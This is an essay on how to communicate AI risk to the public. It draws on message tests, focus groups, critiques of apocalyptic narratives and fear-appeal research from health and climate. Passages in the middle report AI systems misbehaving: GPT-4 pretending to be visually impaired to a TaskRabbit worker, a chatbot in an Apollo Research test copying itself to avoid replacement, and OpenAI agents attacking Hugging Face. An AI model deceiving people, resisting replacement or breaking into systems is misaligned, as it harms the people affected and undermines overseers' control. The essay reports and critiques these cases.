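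It is also unclear how much the film changed public opinion. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions, a result they called "unexpected" in their article's title. Prospective viewers had already heard a great deal about the film, so the publicity may have changed some opinions before the first survey. Opposition to the arms race was also strong by 1983. *The Day After* is good evidence that a film about mass death can hold an enormous audience, but much weaker evidence that such a film changes what people want their government to do.

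### Message tests from 2026

The closest thing to a direct check on the MaxDiff ranking is a study proposed by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab said almost nobody had studied how to get people to act on AI. It planned to show different harms to different groups and measure real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions.

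*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, describes the preregistered, randomised trial that the Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about a harm, and the Lab measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of participants were willing to act.

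Extinction mobilised people least in both the Lab's trial and the MaxDiff test, and the finding is more convincing because they used different methods in different countries. The results differed on what works best. Jobs came first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one, but the American test had no messages about the environment. Which theme comes first depends a lot on which themes researchers include.

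More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is much better evidence of action than a preference between slogans, although the total doesn't show which harm led people to sign. The founder also notes that about 300 people came to the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march, and people who oppose a data centre may care about their water and electricity bills and have no view on AI safety.

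The Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now or that affect others they feel responsible for. This may explain a result in *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, which tested five policy messages using dials that let people rate each message continuously as they heard it. The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. A message about jobs can easily name a company that is sacking people. The 2023 extinction statement blames nobody, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. It would be useful to test whether an extinction message with a clear culprit does better, because part of the apparent problem with the subject may come from how people have written about it.

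American focus groups give more reason to think the public can engage with catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious tested long scripts on conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The scripts began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved to future dangers and finally to regulation. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

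Before the second round, details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with a simple account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible. Engagious had expected that speakers who started with present harms would be credible enough to raise catastrophic ones, but it found that the script also needed a real example.

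The focus groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. So the test can't show how much of the difference came from the Hugging Face story. But it supports half of what Trippenbach and colleagues believe. People did need a real example, and once they had one, they could think clearly about catastrophe. The 2025 argument that AI risk has no precedent in human experience is weaker after the events of 2026, although a break-in at a software company is still very far from extinction.

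Engagious also found a limit to making messages personal. The claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was happening to them, though they were much more willing to believe it about children. By contrast, Wilson found in a pilot study that 52 percent of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk after one short explanation of superintelligence. The study had no control group, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the public can engage with the subject.

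### From jobs and children to safety rules

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about present harms, such as those over chatbots and suicide, will lead to laws that require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. A government could then use the same laws and inspectors against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction.

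Some evidence suggests that people don't need to fear a catastrophe to support rules that would help prevent one. In the first round of focus groups, participants backed all six policies Engagious proposed, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. But agreeing with a policy when a pollster describes it takes no effort. Since support is already high, campaigns about present harms need to add political pressure, and neither result shows that they do.

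Job losses may be the wrong present harm to emphasise. Testing a chatbot for dangerous behaviour could plausibly protect a vulnerable teenager, but it wouldn't stop an employer from replacing an accountant with a safe and reliable AI. People who are angry about unemployment are more likely to want retraining, taxes or limits on automation. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people rarely connect a threat to their own job with politics, and often think it's up to them to retrain. So although jobs won the message test, the theme is only weakly linked to political action and to the rules that would reduce catastrophic risk. Harm to children looks like a better theme on both counts.

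Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns about present harms could end in shallow rules such as age limits for chatbots, parental controls or content warnings. These might calm the public without giving regulators any power over the most dangerous systems. The industry might also fight back by calling the campaigns a moral panic. The researchers say the outcome depends on campaigners presenting each harm as a sign of a wider problem and not treating the first law as a victory. Campaigners would then still have to explain the wider problem, which is why people wanted vivid stories about extinction in the first place.

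Messages about present harms can also be false. In January 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues among Americans but had gained more importance than any other in the past year, which gives politicians a reason to start advertising about it. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, criticises a Blue Rose test of one such advertisement. The script claimed that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, which ITIF says is nowhere near mainstream economic estimates. Blue Rose measured how far the script moved voters towards Democratic candidates, and a false claim about jobs can do that as well as a true one. A voter who believed the false claim would be more worried about AI but know less about it.

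## The case that dramatic stories mislead

Critics think that catastrophe stories, too, leave people more worried and less well informed. The critics make several separate complaints, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

### Attention to present harms

In 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, *Nature*'s editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) to attack it.

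Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, make the same complaint in more detail in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests like the one Angela Lipps alleges, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. Unlike Trippenbach and colleagues, Hanna and Bender think the extinction risk is a fantasy.

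Hanna and Bender's argument is most persuasive when it concerns lawmakers, whose time is limited. They complain that AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments that hinted at an apocalypse and were unenforceable. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna described a Senate forum later that year at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their p(doom). She thought this was the wrong question while the military was using automated systems to pick targets in Gaza. But that forum was the eighth of nine, and earlier ones had dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Nobody knows whether the senators would otherwise have spent the time on present harms such as wrongful arrests.

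If catastrophe stories distract the public, people who have just read one should care less about deepfakes or biased software, or be less willing to support rules against them, than people who read something unrelated. Survey experiments can test this, but they can't show how senators divide their time. For that, researchers would need to look at hearings, budgets and laws.

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since a regulator will have to deal with both, though he accepts that time and money are limited. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, then doctoral students working on AI, argue that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

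Hanna and Bender would be unlikely to accept dividing attention between two risks, because they don't think the second one exists. They describe chatbots as "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason. This description has aged badly, since AI systems can now break into a company's servers. A blogger who reviewed their book in *"The AI Con" Con* thought their account of AI's abilities would have been accurate in 2020. Hanna and Bender haven't changed their minds, and in May 2026 they devoted an episode of their podcast to criticising Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. But the worry about attention doesn't depend on their view of the technology, because a real danger can also draw attention away from other real dangers.

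### Killer robots and missing prompts

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics about stories about AI in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The film they mentioned most was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer, HAL, kills members of the crew. The academics complained that the AI in popular stories usually has a human-like body and is either a servant or a killer. One scientist suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" and asking whether the story still makes sense.

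The interviewees raised a stronger objection than the one about metal bodies. These films usually leave out the people who design and operate the machines, so the machine seems responsible for everything. Someone who expects that kind of story might read about Lipps and overlook the detective who asked for the warrant.

Another interviewee praised the thought experiments in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two of the best-known writers on superintelligence, as wonderful stories that make the subject very easy to discuss. But the interviewee added that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. This is the availability heuristic again, and it applies equally to a vivid story about one teenager and a chatbot.

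These academics wanted stories about the mundane existing uses of AI, such as sorting post and managing supply chains, which few storytellers cover. The academics also thought optimistic stories misled people, for instance by presenting AI as a "silver bullet" for political problems.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their study is evidence of what experts think the public believes, not of what the public believes. Their questions also assumed that some stories were dominant. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Almost all the participants thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one couldn't see AI working as mental health support. Millions of people have since confided in chatbots, with mixed results. Calling a story about the future unrealistic requires a forecast, and these experts' forecasts weren't especially good.

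Some of what they said also supports using scenarios. One liked the idea of young people using forecasting tools to think rigorously about different futures, which is close to what Kokotajlo's team did for *AI 2027*. Another explained that HAL put the mission above the lives of the crew, and called this an error in how people had specified the system. That is roughly the danger many AI safety researchers describe. So a film can show this mechanism correctly, although many viewers probably remember only HAL's sinister voice.

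A newer version of the complaint concerns stories based on true events. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in the *New York Times*. In his version, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and pretended to be visually impaired to get a worker's help.

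The transcripts show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They exchanged messages with the worker on its behalf. When GPT-4 lost track, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas and the worker could. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight. OpenAI left the prompts out of its published account, which Harari's version closely follows.

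Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Quanta Magazine found transcripts of a test like this by Apollo Research, which examines AI systems for deception. The testers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost", then shown it an email that mentioned the coming shutdown and explained how it might copy itself. Hinton said his source was a paragraph published by Anthropic, so he may have had a different test in mind.

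Someone who hears Harari's version comes away thinking that AI came up with a devious plan by itself, while someone who hears the whole story learns that an AI will lie to a stranger if lying helps with its task. The second lesson is less frightening but more accurate, and it is still worth knowing. The *Quanta* writer went too far the other way, however, by concluding that we have no reason to fear AIs tricking us to avoid being shut down unless we tell them to. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not asked them to. The attack doesn't prove that they wanted to survive, but as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in the same essay, an AI that is only role-playing could still do catastrophic damage if it had access to your bank account.

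If dramatic stories give people a wrong picture, those who have just seen one should give worse explanations of how AI could cause harm than those who haven't. They should mention robots or hatred more often, and companies and programmers less often. A rise in worry alone wouldn't confirm the claim, and neither would vague answers, since people who had seen no story might be just as vague.

### Doom as advertising

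Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030 and adding that this was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere, even correct, and still help sell the product.

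Serazio argues that AI companies will recover the enormous sums they have spent only if people use AI in every part of their lives, and that people will do so only if they think the technology is extraordinarily good. Warnings that AI could end civilisation make it seem easily capable of everyday tasks such as answering email, so they help the companies whether or not anybody intends them to. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote.

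Bender goes further than Serazio. She told KQED that "doomers" and "boosters" both believe AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will end. But Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to persuade governments to stop superintelligence, which suggests they don't think it is inevitable.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, questions the signatories' sincerity. It argues that if industry leaders think their present or next systems might wipe us out, they should shut down their data centres immediately. The executives could answer that they fear systems several years away, or that a rival would carry on without them. Both answers are consistent, but they are also very convenient for someone who wants to keep building.

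Even if an executive is insincere, the danger may still be real. Price thinks attacks on the motives of people who give warnings are mostly irrelevant, unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. Motives do affect the credibility of a chief executive about to sell shares, but they matter much less for Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor whom Price cites as a leading voice of concern.

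Serazio's own research also suggests a limit to the argument that doom sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they were about efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. Companies' adverts show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter, and nobody in them mentions extinction. If doom does sell AI, it probably works better on investors than on ordinary customers.

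If warnings about AI work as sales pitches, people who hear them should come to see AI as more powerful and then become keener to use it or invest in it. Seeing AI as more powerful isn't enough to support the claim, because that belief may be accurate. If the same people want stricter rules and avoid the products, the warnings failed as advertising.

### Informing people instead of persuading them

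Some researchers on risk communication, the study of how to tell people about dangers, would object to many of these messages even if they worked as intended. In the interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), the American psychologist recalls that companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology approached him and his colleagues in the 1970s. The companies said that people feared their wonderful technology because they didn't understand it, and wanted the psychologists to fix this. Fischhoff's group found that they could explain nearly everything people needed to know in plain terms, as long as they listened to people first and tested their drafts.

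His method is to gather the evidence on a risk, work out which facts people need for the decisions they face, draft a message about those facts and test it. The test can be as simple as asking a varied group of people to read the draft and say whatever comes into their heads. He calls releasing untested messages "a kind of public health malpractice". He also prefers clear numbers to words such as "likely", which readers interpret differently.

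The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues at Cambridge turned a similar view into five rules, published in *Nature* as *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020). They accept that telling stories often works, but warn scientists against "neat narratives". The last column of the table below applies their rules to AI.

| Rule | What it asks for | How a warning about AI could break it |
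|---|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Help people choose without pushing them | Picking whichever slogan wins the most signatures |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Give benefits and harms, in line with the weight of evidence | Leaving out everything useful that AI does |
| Disclose uncertainties | Say what nobody knows | Writing that AI "will very likely kill everyone" without mentioning that experts disagree |
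| State evidence quality | Say how good the evidence is | Telling the TaskRabbit story without the prompts |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Correct mistaken beliefs that are already going around | Leaving viewers to assume the danger is *The Terminator* |

By this standard, the audience's opinions and decisions matter less than whether they understand and trust the evidence, as Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. A message can therefore succeed even if concern falls, which campaigners would count as a failure. For example, someone who believed the false advertisement about job losses should become calmer after learning the mainstream estimates.

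The standard also rules out false reassurance, which Fischhoff's first clients wanted. Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, quote his 1995 warning that risk communication shouldn't "paper over situations where people are getting a bad deal". They also think a clear ethical reason can justify persuasion. MIRI would presumably say that preventing extinction is such a reason.

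It's also debatable whether the standard applies to campaigners. Kerr and colleagues mainly have in mind experts, civil servants and doctors, whose audiences expect neutral advice. Viewers don't expect that from a campaign film titled *Do not accept*. The standard applies much more clearly to a scientist who lectures on AI or a company that publishes safety tests.

Whether informing people is better than persuading them is a value judgement, so no experiment can settle it. But experiments can test the Cambridge group's hope that communicators can admit uncertainty without losing their audience's trust. They can also test the suspicion behind the rules, that a message written to persuade can change what people support without improving what they know.

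### How small a risk people can ignore

Price's main reply to the editors of *Nature* is that someone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants others to look into it. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to be having one, because sending home someone who is would be much worse.

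His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, argued for hours for a delay because cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

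Price suggests using the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. Taking that risk once with eight billion lives would kill 800 people on average. If the chance of extinction were 5 percent, it would be 500,000 times that limit.

Nobody can measure the chance of extinction from AI, but Price points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either. To the objection known as "Pascal's mugging", that anybody could demand our attention by inventing a big enough disaster, however improbable, he answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on how far we trust those claims, and Hanna and Bender don't trust them at all. Price would ask whether they are sure enough to risk eight billion lives on being right.

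This is a good argument for investigating the risk and telling people about it, but it doesn't support using a film to tell them or excuse leaving out the prompts. People can take a danger seriously on limited evidence and still describe it accurately.

Defenders of dramatic warnings also answer the charge of alarmism by arguing that the facts are alarming. Even the Center for AI Safety's single sentence about extinction is frightening. If a scientist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die, saying so plainly will alarm people, and talking about "long-term challenges" would mislead them. Calm language can hide a danger, as it would have if Fischhoff had given his first clients what they wanted.

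If the facts cause most of the fear, as this answer implies, a plain account of an AI catastrophe should worry people nearly as much as a vivid account of the same events. If the vivid version worries them much more, the extra worry comes from how the story is told. That worry could still be justified, because the plain version might have left people less worried than the evidence warrants.

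## Whether fear moves people to act or makes them turn away

An accurate warning can fail if it frightens people so much that they stop listening. Some health workers object to gruesome anti-smoking adverts for this reason, and Trippenbach and colleagues expect warnings about extinction to make people stop listening too. Psychologists have tested the idea on health messages since the 1950s, but there is less evidence about climate change and very little about AI.

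In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students lectures on tooth decay, some much more frightening than others, and found that the mildest lecture changed the students' habits most. According to the article *Appeal to fear in health care*, they described how people react to alarming subjects by no longer paying attention, turning on the person giving the warning, forgetting the message, or playing down the threat. Later researchers mostly failed to find that milder warnings work better, but they kept the idea that frightened people sometimes turn away, and tried to explain when.

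### The extended parallel process model

The best-known explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the American communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who receive a frightening message first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

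People who think they can take an action that works will try to reduce the danger, a response Witte called danger control. People who see no way to reduce it turn to what he called fear control, reducing their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with the messenger.

Suppose a charity sends older people a leaflet about criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone and beg for money. The leaflet suggests that each family agree on a secret password. A reader's response depends on what she believes about the scam and the password.

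| | She thinks a password would work and is easy to agree on | She thinks nothing would stop the scammers |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the scam is serious and could happen to her | She rings her son and they choose a password (danger control) | She bins the leaflet and tells herself she would know her son's voice anywhere (fear control) |
| She thinks the scam is rare or minor | She agrees that it's a sensible idea and forgets about it | She stops reading |

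If the model is right, fear helps only readers who also believe the password will work. A frightened reader who sees no remedy is as exposed to scammers as before, and more upset. The charity can't choose which of these readers opens the leaflet, so it can only give them reasons to take the scam seriously and to trust the password.

Some researchers take the model to mean that, without efficacy information, fear appeals work less well, while others take it to mean that they backfire and leave people less willing to act than if they had seen nothing.

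### What the health experiments found

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled health experiments and found that strong fear appeals persuaded people better than weak ones. People changed their behaviour most when a strong fear appeal also made a strong case that they could deal with the threat, and reacted most defensively when that case was weak.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, attributed the field's conflicting results to flawed methods. They therefore accepted only experiments that tested every combination of high and low threat and efficacy, and that measured what people did, not just what they intended. Six experiments qualified. In those, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and more efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that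 nobody should use a threatening message unless pilot studies show that it also increases efficacy.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) reached a much more optimistic conclusion from far more data, covering 127 papers and 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message moved people towards what it recommended by *d* = 0.29, compared with a milder message or none. About 61 in 100 people who saw the frightening message ended up above the other group's average. The effect was 0.43 when the message included efficacy information and 0.21 when it didn't. It was also 0.43 for messages that asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that asked for repeated effort, such as exercise.

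Tannenbaum and colleagues' conclusion that there was no condition in which fear appeals backfired is slightly too strong. When a message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that helps their self-esteem, such as tanning, the estimated effect was −0.11, with a 95 percent interval from −0.41 to 0.18, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a moderate backfire. But the overall evidence is clearly against the idea that fear appeals without efficacy information usually make things worse. It also did not support the predictions they drew from terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues use to explain why people dismiss warnings about extinction.

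In the 21 samples where researchers compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderately frightening one (*d* = −0.05). Written messages had an effect of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for pictures and videos. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that frightening films persuade people better than frightening prose.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to test which kind of efficacy information makes frightening messages better at changing intentions and behaviour. The messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended action works (for example, that the vaccine is the most effective way to prevent tetanus) and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference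 (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without).

Self-efficacy may still matter. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one paper that varied the two kinds of efficacy information separately, Sue Wurtele and James Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of effect sizes, its fear appeal had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy information, −0.11 with self-efficacy information alone, 0.75 with response efficacy information alone and 1.22 with both. Each number comes from just 40 women, and together they make little sense. Also, most people already know how to get a vaccination. They may need more reassurance about an unfamiliar action, such as persuading a politician to regulate AI companies.

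### Why the reviews disagree

Public bodies and researchers still disagree about whether to use fear. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. In 2018, Gerjo Kok and colleagues called confidence in fear appeals a "false belief", and several groups of researchers published replies.

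The reviews agree that fear works better with efficacy information. They disagree about how well it works without it.

| Review | Evidence | Outcome | Effect with efficacy information | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 | None found |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 (the action works) | 0.18 |

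The reviews in the last two rows are not independent. Albarracín worked on both, and Bigsby and Albarracín started from the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected and added only 15 new comparisons.

One reason for the disagreement is that a message without efficacy information doesn't always leave its audience feeling helpless. A smoker knows she could quit and that it would be good for her, even if the advert doesn't say so. Peters and colleagues included only experiments that deliberately varied efficacy, so their low-efficacy groups are more likely to have doubted the remedy.

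The reviews also use different comparison groups. When a study had several, Tannenbaum and colleagues chose the group that saw no message, if there was one. A frightening leaflet about tetanus also teaches people what tetanus is and how to prevent it, so part of the 0.29 effect probably comes from information rather than fear. Comparing a film about AI risk with a film about gardening likewise mixes the effects of information and fear.

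Results also depend on what researchers measure, because it's easier to change what people say than what they do. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated if it included a fear appeal. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which left them with six studies, too few to rule out a small effect of fear without efficacy.

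Bigsby and Albarracín found 15 papers in which researchers gave all participants a frightening message and varied the efficacy information. Efficacy information changed intentions and behaviour by *d* = 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. The 0.79 estimate may be the most useful one for campaigners because it doesn't rely on comparing different studies. But some of the weaker messages told people that the recommended action was difficult or ineffective, which a sensible campaigner wouldn't do, so adding efficacy information to an ordinary warning should help less.

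These reviews don't cover whether people's beliefs are accurate, and a fear appeal can make them less so. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Fear of one medical danger may have made another seem more plausible. Someone who watches a frightening film about AI could similarly become more willing to believe any negative claim about it, true or false.

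### Doom and gloom about the climate

Most health experiments concern dangers that people can reduce by themselves. Climate change is more like AI risk, because no single person can stop it. Fear appeals about the environment had an effect of 0.06 in Bigsby and Albarracín's review, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for a similar group of topics.

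*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to pictures and icons of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but generally didn't motivate personal engagement. People engaged most with non-threatening images that connected to their everyday concerns.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions.

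After reading the frightening message, people were 12.1 percent more willing than the control group to share information about climate change on social media, the largest gain from any of the eleven interventions. The researchers asked them to share a fact about how much people could cut their food emissions by eating less meat and dairy, not the frightening message itself.

The doom and gloom message wasn't the most effective for any other outcome. The exercise that made climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. These gains are small, partly because average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, leaving little room to rise.

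Vlasceanu and colleagues also measured actual effort. Participants could search pages for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page they finished. Participants finished an average of 5.2 out of a possible eight pages. None of the eleven messages led people to plant more trees than the control group, and several, including the doom and gloom message, led them to plant fewer.

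Those people may have felt that planting a tree was pointless against such an enormous problem. This would be fear control, or something close to it, since they doubted that the action would work. Or they may just have been tired, because the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and the tree-planting task came at the end of the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some messages still reduced tree planting, while five others increased it. The doom and gloom message was not among the five, so either explanation remains possible.

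The doom and gloom message also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate. This finding is less secure than the others, because the researchers estimated these people's earlier beliefs with a statistical model rather than asking about them. If it holds for AI, campaigners could misjudge a frightening film if they judged it by how often people shared it. Most of those people would already agree with the film, and it might be putting off sceptics.

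Giving people something personal to think about isn't enough either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of many climate messages, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, which environmental organisations widely promote, did not change what they did. A footprint calculator shows people how much they contribute to the problem, but not whether cutting back would make any difference.

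### An experiment with fear and hope about AI

Johanna Roniger tested frightening messages about AI for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford and described the results in a forum post, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk). She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One covered only the risks, one was more hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce them, and one began with fear and moved on to hope.

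| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Judged risk of an AI catastrophe | Fear article raised it most, then the mixed article, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it, with no reliable difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk more about AI risk | Fear and hope articles raised it a little |

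The fear article increased the share of people who rated the risk extremely high from 2 percent to 9 percent. If the four groups were the same size, those shares are about 6 people and 27 people. The article also cut the share who rated it extremely low to a third of the control group's. Roniger's analysis suggests that the article worked by making people afraid, but that readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which offset some of the effect.

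The regulation results are the most relevant to the extended parallel process model. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt more afraid or if they thought it would work, and believing it would work seemed to matter more. Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation most on average, apparently because they found the article more credible and had more faith in regulation. Bigsby and Albarracín likewise found that in health, it helped to tell people that the recommended action works.

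By contrast, the more hopeful people felt, the less they supported a pause. This may be reasonable, because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want one. A campaigner who wants a pause and one who wants a regulator might therefore choose different articles, even if they agree about the danger.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. With about 300 people per group, a difference between two articles would usually have to exceed about *d* = 0.16 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed meaningful differences among the three. Roniger wrote only one article for each tone, so, as a commenter pointed out, something else about the articles could explain the results. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis.

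Her questions measured how risky people judged AI to be, not how well they understood it, and those judgments are only loosely connected to their views on policy. Roniger noted that Republicans already judged the risks to be higher but supported regulation less, so frightening them further may not be the best way to persuade them.

### Why AI is different from smoking or tetanus

Smokers can lower their own risk of cancer by quitting, and a tetanus vaccination protects the person who gets it. People can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe on their own, because that would require changing what a few companies and governments do.

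Efficacy information about extinction is hard to write honestly. Actions that one person can easily take, such as signing a petition, probably won't make much difference alone, and no one person can bring about the measures that might, such as an international treaty. Experts also disagree about which rules would work. A message telling people that their signature will save the world might well score highly on perceived efficacy, but it would be false.

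People who see no sensible way to act on a fear may do something that doesn't help. In his *Chicago Sun-Times* column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg puts that question to Google's chatbot Gemini. He also mentions one neighbour who is very worried about AI and another who is storing freeze-dried food. The second neighbour may feel better prepared, but the food would be useful in very few AI catastrophes.

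Psychologists have doubted that fear leads directly to action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of road safety research, cites Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's argument that emotions directly affect people's thoughts more than their behaviour, so you can't predict what someone will do just from knowing they are afraid. The review also describes the view of Roy Baumeister and colleagues that emotions mainly teach people lessons for next time. For example, a driver who frightens himself by overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again. People have few chances to learn from fear of AI in this way, because ordinary people haven't had a near miss with an out-of-control AI and so have no habit of their own to correct.

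Present harms often have a personal remedy. Families can agree on a password against voice scams, and parents can stop a child from using a chatbot. The extended parallel process model therefore gives campaigners a reason to talk about present harms apart from their vividness. But a personal remedy can also make people less likely to seek a political one. A mother who has taken a chatbot away from her child may see no need to write to her representative about the danger to other children.

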